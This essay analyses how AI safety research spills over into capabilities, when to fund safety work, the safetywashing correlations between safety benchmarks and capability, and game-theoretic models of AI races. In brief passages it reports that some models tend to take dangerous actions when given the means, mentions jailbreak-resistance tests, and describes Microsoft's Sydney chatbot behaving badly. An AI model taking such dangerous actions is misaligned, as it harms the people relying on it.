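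## Safety work that also advances capabilities

Even under a cap on capability research, AI can still speed up through the spillovers of safety research.

### How safety research speeds up AI

Safety work often advances capabilities by making models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as a step towards AI that does what people want. Such a model is also easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more capability research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, add that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to please people may also make it more capable.

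Other safety research improves training directly. Scalable oversight, for instance, is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers increasingly use the term for methods that give a model feedback on its reasoning steps and make it better at mathematics.

An AI that writes code and runs experiments for safety researchers can do the same for capability researchers, who usually have more compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could speed up both kinds of research, but that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

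Some safety work adds little or nothing to capabilities. In the tests for *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because a filter blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the model. A filter like this doesn't change the model itself, though it may make the product easier to release.

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. The outcome depends on which arrives first, so faster progress overall can be good or bad. Gan describes moving compute between capability and safety research as a quantitative form of this idea. A safety project with spillovers advances both kinds of technology. In the constant-rate example, such a project neither helps nor hurts when it speeds up learning and AI arrival by the same percentage.

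That break-even point may be too generous, because laws, audits and public debate don't speed up along with the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes this argument about automation. If a tool doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, institutions would have half as long to respond.

### Timing with a random arrival rate

Like the constant-rate example, the calculations on timing are illustrations.

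Suppose again that ordinary safety research lowers the risk on arrival at rate a. Let q be the risk if AI arrived today, and let M be the expected value of e^(−aτ), where τ is the time left until AI arrives. Waiting then lowers the expected risk from q to qM.

Now consider a task that adds g to safety knowledge and k to the chance that AI arrives now. If g is small, the knowledge removes about a share g of the later risk, which is worth gqM. The spillover costs k times the value of waiting, or k(q − qM). The task is worth doing if

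g · M > k · (1 − M).

The risk q cancels out, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about this task if they agree on M.

In the constant-rate example M never changes, so a task that fails the test today will also fail it in ten years, but M rises if AI is getting closer. Suppose AI will arrive within the next 20 years, with every moment equally likely, and a is 0.1 per year. The table shows how much spillover is acceptable for a task that removes 1 percent of later risk.

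| Years left in which AI could arrive | M | Largest acceptable increase in the chance of arrival now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 0.91 | 9.7 points |

Safety work that doesn't advance capabilities should come first, as it would if AI's arrival date were fixed. Work that advances capabilities a lot is better done late, when little time remains before AI arrives and so little can be lost by speeding up its arrival.

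Safety work that also advances capabilities is best done late, but not as late as possible. For example, a task that removes 1 percent of later risk but adds one percentage point to the chance of immediate arrival does harm if done at the start and is most valuable after about ten years. Waiting longer would make the task even safer to do, but by then AI has quite possibly arrived already, and other research has removed much of the risk.

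The case for waiting also depends on k staying the same. A better training method probably speeds up whatever research is under way, which raises the arrival rate by some percentage. Suppose the task raises it by 10 percent for a month. To break even, the task must remove 0.055 percent of later risk with 20 years left, or 0.043 percent with two years left. Waiting now has almost no advantage, because the same percentage increase adds more when the arrival rate is higher.

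### Timing with accumulated research

In Gan's takeoff model, AI arrives after developers complete a fixed amount of research, equal to 31.7 months of work at their initial capacity. Capacity doubles every year, so after 18 months at full speed, developers do 2.83 times as much research per month as they did at the start.

If a safety project contributes the equivalent of one month of initial capacity, developers can stop 1/2.83 months earlier, or about 0.35 months (11 days). The saving is the same whether the contribution comes in month 1 or month 17.

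If all the danger came at completion, safety knowledge would be equally useful whenever researchers gained it. A project that contributes a tenth of a month of initial capacity would have to remove 0.30 percent of the risk to break even at Gan's fitted learning rate.

When danger is spread over the takeoff period, as in Gan's calibration, the same project must remove 0.46 percent of later hazard to break even if done at the start, 0.37 percent if done at month 12 and 0.22 percent if done at month 15. So there is still some reason to do such work late. An early contribution brings every later capability level forward, which gives researchers less time to prepare for each one. A late contribution doesn't change when the earlier levels arrive, and it shortens the time that developers spend running dangerous models.

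This result depends on the contribution being the same size at each date. If the project instead raises current research capacity by 10 percent for a month, it contributes twice as much at month 12 as at the start. It would then have to remove 0.46 percent of later hazard if done at the start, 0.74 percent at month 12 and 0.53 percent at month 15, so the start is now the best of these three dates.

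Before postponing a project because of its spillovers, a planner should ask how those spillovers would grow as the field grows. A one-off result that saves a fixed amount of work is better published late. There is much less reason, and sometimes none, to delay a method that makes all research a bit faster.

### If others would have found it anyway

Researchers often defend work with spillovers by saying that someone else would soon have done it. In the constant-rate example, with both rates at 0.1 a year, suppose a published method raises the arrival rate. If others would have found the method a year later, the harm is 18 percent of what it would be if nobody else ever found it. If others would have taken five years, the harm is 63 percent of that amount.

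The defence that others would have found the capability part anyway works only if they would have found it sooner than the safety part. If they would have found both a year later, the harm and the benefit both shrink to 18 percent of their original size, so a harmful project stays harmful. If they would have found the capability part after a year and the safety part never, only the harm shrinks, and a project that would otherwise just break even does over five times as much good as harm.

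The defence is even weaker with accumulated research. Suppose capability researchers would have spent a month of initial capacity finding the method themselves. If safety researchers publish it first, that capacity is free for other work, and AI still arrives 0.35 months earlier. The arrival date stays the same only if the capability researchers do the work anyway, or would have got the result without effort.

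### Gan's test of 13 technologies

Gan examines spillovers by considering a regulator who must divide a developer's compute before anyone knows how safety research works. The regulator chooses fixed shares for capability research, safety research and customers. The shares must keep delays within 12 months and keep customers' loss of service within a service budget, which in the baseline is 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during a full-speed takeoff.

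Gan compares 11,804 possible divisions under 13 assumptions about safety research, which he calls technologies. These are a baseline, nine that each change one feature of it, and three that combine several changes. A division's regret under a technology is its probability of catastrophe minus the lowest probability that a fully informed regulator could have reached with any division. The regulator picks the division whose largest regret across the technologies is smallest.

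Three of the technologies include spillovers. With a research share x and a safety share s, capability research then runs at

√[(x + 0.2s) / (x₀ + 0.2s₀)]

times its full-speed pace at the same date and capability level, where x₀ and s₀ are the usual shares of 50 and 5 percent. Each unit of safety compute counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project's assumption about published safety work implies the same ratio (5 percent of compute for a 25 percent safety share). Neither number comes from a measurement.

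The chosen division gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. The table assumes that developers can use all freed compute to serve customers once takeoff ends.

| Assumption about safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0 |
| Half as productive | 88.4% | 0 |
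| 1.5 times as productive | 30.7% | 0 |
| Productivity triples over takeoff | 62.5% | 0 |
| Half of early knowledge survives | 77.1% | 0 |
| Learning also rises with total compute | 35.2% | 0 |
| Spillovers | 58.7% | 5.44 |
| Some danger continues after takeoff | 84.7% | 0 |
| Full danger continues after takeoff | 99.3% | 0 |
| Weak productivity, fading knowledge, spillovers | 98.1% | 0.24 |
| Half productivity that rises, fading knowledge | 94.5% | 0 |
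| Learning rises with total compute, spillovers | 36.2% | 5.90 |

Spillovers cause all of the regret, which is 5.90 points at worst, but regret doesn't measure the harm they do. In the plain spillover case, the chosen division gives a risk of 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without spillovers. By Gan's formula, AI arrives only 0.2 months earlier.

Because AI arrives slightly earlier, customers get better service sooner, and the regulator uses less of the service budget than it allowed for. The regret arises because an informed regulator would spend the rest on more safety research and reduce the risk to about 53 percent. The regulator in the test can't do this, because the same division must also stay within the budget if there are no spillovers.

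This also explains why it is more useful here to know whether there are spillovers than whether safety research is weak. Without spillovers, the productivity of safety research doesn't affect AI's arrival date or the service that customers lose, so the same divisions are feasible however productive the research is. Their ranking hardly changes either. Learning that safety research was weak would leave the regulator's worst regret at 5.90 points, while learning whether there were spillovers would reduce it to zero.

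Gan finds a similar pattern under other assumptions. If freed compute can't serve customers after takeoff, the worst regret is 4.86 points. Across 12 variants of the other inputs, regret ranges from 7.2 to 10.7 points with spillovers and never exceeds 1.13 points without them.

The result covers a regulator who has already decided how much service to give up and only chooses how to divide the compute. Someone deciding how much service to give up, or whether to develop AI at all, would care a great deal whether the risk was 31 or 97 percent. The test also assumes that the regulator could learn about spillovers perfectly and for free, but could never revise its choice. A regulator who could change the shares after a few months would lose less by not knowing the spillovers at the start.

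Spillovers also shift dates much more when capability research gets little compute. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, they bring completion forward by about five months. A regulator that caps capability research more tightly therefore needs to watch more closely what safety researchers publish.

### The dispute over human feedback

The most detailed public argument about the size of a spillover concerns RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (January 2023) defended the work he did on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

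Christiano argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones. Building RLHF would show where it fails, and more ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

Christiano gave several reasons to expect a small spillover. Developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers. The more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. Safety researchers are also a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to its progress should be small.

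In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days, but he called both wild guesses.

He also thought that holding RLHF back would gain little time. He expected that people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly, much as chips can accumulate during a pause, and that this would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

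One commenter strongly disagreed. They saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. In the year and a half between the two, no other capability lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The commenter took this as evidence that the work had not been inevitable.

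Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they settled what they were measuring. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted this as plausible and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly toward general AI and might start a race between Microsoft and Google.

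The estimate in weeks is for the release of ChatGPT, whereas Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own earlier work. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought that a version trained on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect. In his view, people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

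Later in the thread, the critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, and considered it commercially unviable because it behaved so badly. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the alternatives to RLHF were much worse than Christiano believed. But the critic had only an outside observer's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

The critic's best point was that some people had defended RLHF research as work that nobody else would do, and later excused its spillovers by saying that others would have done it anyway. As the calculation above shows, both claims can be true only if others would have been slower to find the safety benefits than the commercial ones.

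Christiano conceded part of this. The objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work on RLHF didn't work well even with models as large as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed the basic method. He had expected methods like debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

But he thought the strongest case for harm was that people concerned about safety had helped train language models, with or without RLHF. If he is right, a project's spillovers can come as much from the people and infrastructure it brings into the field as from its results.

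The harm from AI arriving a few weeks sooner depends on what kind of work safety requires. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study real examples of the problems. If so, safety work that advances capabilities years before that point may do little harm, since the systems worth studying would also arrive a few weeks sooner. It does more harm if safety depends on slow theoretical work or new laws, which faster progress in AI would not speed up.

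### What safety benchmarks show

The tests that developers use to measure safety may also provide evidence. If the models that score higher on them are usually just the more capable ones, some apparent safety progress may be capability progress.

Ren and colleagues tested this on models from 2024 and earlier. They combined 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the tests to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. Then they correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings.

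| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by another model | 79% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
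| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as safety progress. They recommend that researchers work on properties that don't improve automatically as models grow, and that anyone who introduces a new safety test report its correlation with capability.

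Small changes in a measure can greatly change how strongly it correlates with accuracy. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. Its correlation with accuracy was 96 percent, compared with 20 percent for a measure of calibration alone.

These correlations are weak evidence about spillovers, which occur when safety research makes models more capable. A high correlation means only that more capable models do better on a safety test. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by building a larger model, without any safety research. A method for resisting jailbreaks could affect a score that is unrelated to capability and still hasten AI by making the product safe enough to sell. At most, a high correlation is a reason to check whether a method developed to improve the score also improves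 the model in general.

More recent studies have less uniform results. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tend to take dangerous actions when they have the means, and compared the results with users' ratings of the same models. The correlation between safety and user ratings was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most highly rated models, was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was both highly rated and comparatively safe.

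In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48 for safety, slightly lower than V3.2, a related model without reasoning, which scored 0.52. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often against models that did better on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.47), and those models also scored higher for cultural sensitivity (+0.84). With the average differences between models and between languages removed, the correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23. So a model that is unusually capable in one language isn't noticeably harder to attack in that language. Ren and colleagues studied the differences between models that this adjustment removes, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

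*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) may be the most careful recent study. Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judged whether records of an AI agent's actions were safe. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.76 with the test's official score, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. With the first nine models, this second correlation had been 0.85.

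Wang and colleagues also found that two safety measures seemed to conflict in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They tested whether safety scores help predict success at ordinary tasks once general knowledge is accounted for, and found no clear link. But with about 20 models, they could have reliably detected only a very strong one. Much of the published evidence on safety and capability comes from samples of about this size, so any single correlation may be unreliable.

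These studies compare finished models. None measures how much earlier AI will arrive because of a particular piece of safety research, which is the number that the timing calculations and Gan's test need. Researchers could estimate part of it by training the same model with and without a safety method, using the same compute, and measuring how much capability the method adds. They would still have to estimate how much the method speeds up later research, how much new investment it attracts, and how soon someone else would have found it. Nobody has measured the quantities behind Christiano's few days and Gan's ratio of 0.2, so both figures are guesses.

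## When to spend on safety, and whether to slow research to pay for it

Extra safety research can use compute that would otherwise serve customers or compute taken from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays AI's arrival, while taking it from customers leaves the arrival date unchanged if there are no spillovers. Gan compares the two sources by measuring both in lost customer services.

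### What each source costs

In Gan's model, the value of services to customers is the quality of the AI times the square root of the compute used for the services. Quality rises tenfold during takeoff. Under the baseline service budget, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during a full-speed takeoff, or about two months of service at the average rate.

Suppose customers pay for all the extra safety work and keep a constant share i of compute, instead of their usual 45 percent. They then lose a fraction

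1 − √(i/0.45)

of their services during takeoff. A budget of 11.5 percent leaves them with 35.2 percent of compute, and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Safety research runs about 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent with no delay.

The developer could also move one more percentage point of compute to safety research. If it takes that point from capability research, how much it loses depends on how much compute customers can use after takeoff, when capability research no longer needs its share.

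| Effect of one more point for safety | Taken from customers | Taken from research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | Taken from research, if customers can't use more than 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of takeoff | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Share of takeoff services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
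| Hazard removed per 1% of services | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

The point removes about 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research, because safety researchers also get more time before each new capability arrives. Longer exposure to the existing models cancels about a fifth of the benefit of the extra time.

Slower research hurts customers in two ways. Better models reach them later, so they lose 0.95 percent of takeoff services for each point. They also wait longer for takeoff to end. If they can then use all the freed compute, their share of compute jumps from 35 to 95 percent and the value of their services rises by 64 percent, so they lose a lot from even a short delay. But chips set up for training may be badly suited to serving customers. If customers' share can only return to 45 percent, the value rises by 13 percent and they lose much less by waiting.

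### The funding threshold

Taking a point from research removes 1.25 times as much hazard as taking it from customers. Research is therefore the better source if customers lose less than 1.25 times as much as a result, or less than 1.57 percent of takeoff services. They lose 0.95 percent because quality improvements arrive later, so the loss from takeoff ending later must be less than 0.62 percent.

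Services are most valuable at the end of takeoff, when 0.11 months of them amount to 1.81 percent of the total. Taking compute from research is therefore worthwhile if the end of takeoff raises the value of services by less than 0.62/1.81, or 34 percent. The rise is 34 percent when customers receive 63.5 percent of all compute after takeoff.

Gan calls this 63.5 percent the funding threshold. The extra safety compute should come from customers if they can use a larger share than this after takeoff, and from capability research otherwise.

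A larger service budget raises the threshold, because customers lose more from each further unit taken when they have less compute left. At a budget of 30.2 percent, customers keep 22 percent of compute and the threshold reaches 95 percent, the most they can receive after takeoff in the model. Above that budget, taking the next unit from research always loses less than taking it from customers.

The table shows how other assumptions move the threshold at a budget of 11.5 percent.

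| Change from the baseline | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research usually gets 35 percent of compute, not 50 | 46.6% |
| Capability research usually gets 65 percent | 97.4% |
| Service value rises with the fourth root, not the square root | 239.9% |
| Service value rises with the power 3/4 | 42.9% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% |
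| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Full-speed risk is 25 percent, not 75 | 63.5% |

Whether compute for safety should come from research or from customer services depends partly on research's share, since losing one percentage point delays research less when that share is large. It also depends on how customers value the services. If their gains from additional compute shrink quickly, they also lose more with each successive cut. The level of danger does not affect the choice, because it changes the benefit of taking compute from either source in the same proportion. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore still agree on which to cut.

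In the baseline, compute for safety should come from the customers' share if customers can use the freed compute, but the evidence Gan cites gives some reason to doubt this. The answer changes when capability research gets more than 64 percent of compute. Research made up an estimated three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

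Demand data also support taking the compute from research. When prices fall by 1 percent, customers buy just over 1 percent more AI output in the short run, but square-root valuation implies they would buy 2 percent more. The smaller response suggests that extra services lose value much faster than the baseline assumes, which would raise the threshold far above 100 percent. But customers may respond more strongly in the long run, so this evidence doesn't settle the question either.

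Assumptions about what happens after takeoff can also create benefits that aren't real. In one test, Gan sets customers' share of compute back to 45 percent after takeoff, even though they could use more. The best two-stage schedule then gives customers 93 percent of compute when AI is almost finished, and delays completion to keep serving them. Catastrophe risk falls to 38.6 percent, but only because finishing counts as a loss for customers in the model. The gain disappears if customers can have as much compute after takeoff as before.

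### Doing more of the safety work early

The developer can also change the safety share over time. Gan looks for better schedules while keeping the budget at 11.5 percent and capability research at half of compute. The best schedule found with a single change of shares gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for the first 12 months and the usual 5 percent afterwards. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent.

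A schedule with up to twelve steps lowers it to 51.0 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for a constant share, and still delays nothing. Safety research starts with more than a third of compute and is back at 5 percent by month 15, when AI is halfway through the capability range. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same change in timing lowers risk from 16.3 to 13.8 percent. (These are the best schedules from a numerical search, which doesn't prove that no better ones exist.)

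The developer can do so much safety work early because customers lose less then. Compute and model quality both grow during takeoff, so a given share of compute is worth over eight times as much to customers at the end as at the start. By month 12, the schedule with one change has produced as much safety knowledge as 19.8 months at the usual safety share, compared with 16.5 months for the constant schedule. The schedule with one change is still slightly ahead at the end of takeoff.

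On the best schedule, moving a little compute between safety and customers brings no gain at any date. From this condition, Gan derives how fast the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should change:

2 · σ̇/σ − 2 · θ/A − (G − 2r) − μ · Ḟ.

Here σ is the productivity of safety research, θ is the current catastrophe hazard, and A is the hazard still ahead. G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate, and μ · Ḟ is the growth rate of model quality. The ratio falls as the remaining hazard runs out, because new knowledge then has less to protect against. It also falls as compute and quality grow, because taking compute from customers then gives up more value.

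With constant safety productivity, compute growth alone lowers the ratio by 10.5 percent a month after discounting. The shrinking hazard matters less at first. On the full-speed path, A falls at a monthly rate of 0.3 percent at the start, 3 percent at month 12 and 10 percent at month 15. For most of the first year, then, the main reason to do safety work early is that it takes less from customers.

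Safety productivity can reverse this only if it rises quickly. It must grow by more than 5.5 percent a month just to offset the growth of compute. If it rises with AI capability, it must also increase more than 3.2-fold over takeoff, because better models raise the value of customers' compute by that much. The tripling that Gan used to test pauses is slightly too small. If productivity triples and early knowledge also fades by half, the best ratio can rise for part of takeoff. Ord guessed that later research could be worth ten times as much, which would be enough if the whole gain came within takeoff, but he was writing about decades.

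### Combining early work with slower research

At the baseline budget, changing when the developer spends on safety reduces risk more than slowing research does. If customers can't use more than 45 percent of compute, the best constant split cuts capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent of compute, which delays completion by 1.2 months and lowers risk from 57.7 to 54.8 percent. When the developer can also choose the timing of safety spending, slowing research lowers risk by less than one percentage point beyond what timing alone achieves.

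The next table gives the lowest risk that Gan found with twelve-step schedules. Slowing research becomes more valuable as the budget grows.

| Service budget | Only customers pay | Research may slow, and customers can use all freed compute | Research may slow, and customers can't use more than 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

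With the larger budgets, the developer should slow research mostly at the beginning. An early slowdown gives safety researchers more time before every later capability arrives, and it happens while the models in use are still fairly safe. Even at a budget of 69.1 percent, the largest delay to any capability is 2.8 months if customers can use the freed compute and 5.1 months if they can't.

### Learning first, then developing

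Gan's work on risk caps leads to a much more drastic policy. The regulator promises to keep the hazard to at most 0.0492 a month and the delay to at most 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, keeping the final model in use would carry a hazard 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve that hazard almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so even the fastest possible learning takes 17 of the 30 months available.

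For the first year, the developer does only safety research. It then follows the normal development path one year late. From then until takeoff ends in month 30, it gives capability research an eighth of its compute instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. By the end of takeoff, the developer has learned as much as it would in about 80 months of spending the usual share of its compute on safety.

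If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent. If it is only 0.69 times that productive, the policy just meets the cap and leaves a risk of 8 percent.

Under this policy, customers get nothing for two and a half years. Gan estimates that they lose 13 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. The percentage is this low because more than nine tenths of the five-year value comes after the second year. In the model's units, the policy gives up about 35 times as much as the schedule that lowers risk to 51 percent. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the loss rises to 43 percent of five-year services.

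A regulator who is confident that the productivity of safety research is at least the fitted value can choose a version that sacrifices less service. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent and leaves a risk of 8 percent. Customers still lose about half of their services over the first two years.

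The plan depends heavily on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it stops working by the end of takeoff, the productivity of safety research must be 1.07 times the fitted value to meet the cap, up from 0.69 times. At the fitted productivity, a year of learning followed by normal development would then break the regulator's promise. A schedule with more late learning might still keep the promise, since Gan's calculation rules out every schedule only if productivity is below 0.49 times the fitted value.

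Spillovers are also a serious problem for this policy. If compute spent on safety advanced AI a fifth as much as compute spent on capability research, the year devoted only to safety research would produce as much AI progress as 8.4 months at full speed. The developer would then have much less time to learn before stronger models arrived.

### Why growth models put safety spending later

Some economists reach the opposite conclusion about timing. As Gan describes it, *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In the 2020 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth paper, Aschenbrenner divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both models, research shifts toward safety as society gets richer if extra consumption loses value quickly.

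Aschenbrenner suggests that people may now be able to destroy themselves but not yet be rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that growth leads to larger sacrifices for safety because extra consumption matters less to richer people and they have a more valuable future to lose.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models measure the value of what people give up. Suppose compute doubles and customers keep the same share of it. With the square-root valuation, a small cut in that share loses them 41 percent more value than it would have before the doubling. If the value of services rises with their logarithm, the loss is unchanged, and if extra services lose value even faster, the loss is smaller. In that last case, people give up less for safety work by postponing it until compute has grown, as in the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner.

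The data on demand are closer to the logarithm than to the square root, which weakens the case for both early safety work and making customers pay. The shrinking hazard is still a reason to act early, but a weak one for most of the first year.

Gan's assumption that danger ends with takeoff also contributes to the shift away from safety research, but letting the danger continue slows that shift without reversing it.

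The last difference is that, in the baseline, safety research at a constant share doesn't speed up as compute grows. This seems pessimistic, since a developer with more compute can run more safety experiments. If the part of safety research that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute no longer favors early work.

These models also cover very different periods. A society can grow richer over generations and then spend more on safety, but a developer in an 18-month takeoff can't wait that long. Waiting may not work in the growth model either. According to the summary in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

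Gan's funding model has one regulator controlling a single developer, so the objection that nobody chooses safety for the whole world applies to it too.

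## How competition sets the arrival date

When several developers compete, each chooses how fast to work or how careful to be, and the arrival date depends on all of their choices. Most models of such races are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to be first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a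 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

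s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent.

In a race among n teams, a team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), where e is the enmity between teams, so weaker teams take larger risks. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table applies these formulas, from Armstrong and colleagues, at an enmity of 0.5.

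| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Teams are safest in every column of the table when they know no one's capability, including their own. If they know only their own, weak teams cut safety. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except in the table's case where teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5). Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

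Less enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this game to study a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share very large profits. If the promise lowered enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams and μ = 1 would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

In this game, a team that skimps on safety finishes ahead of its rivals, but the model doesn't determine how many months earlier AI arrives. It also sets the value of a disaster at zero, so a race can never leave the teams worse off than having no AI.

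### Racing toward something nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, drop both restrictions. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe, but delays arrival. The conditional doom risk is the chance of such a catastrophe given that somebody has built AGI.

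Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms grows but the industry's total resources, such as money and chips, stay the same, firms shift some resources from safety to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it arrives.

The model also has a critical market size, which is the number of firms above which the expected payoff of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it. Firms race even when the market is larger than this.

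An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI that works is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, while doom is a loss of 300 for every firm. Building AGI then has a positive expected value only if the risk of doom is below 25 percent. If competition pushes the risk to 30 percent, the firm that builds AGI can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. It would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it at the same risk, the firm can expect −90, so it is still 70 better off winning. The expected loss from doom is the same whoever wins, so the advantage of winning would still be 70 if doom were ten times as bad.

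In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda says that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models AGI as an investment race, similarly concludes that rivals undervalue the option to wait because each sees coming second as an existential threat.

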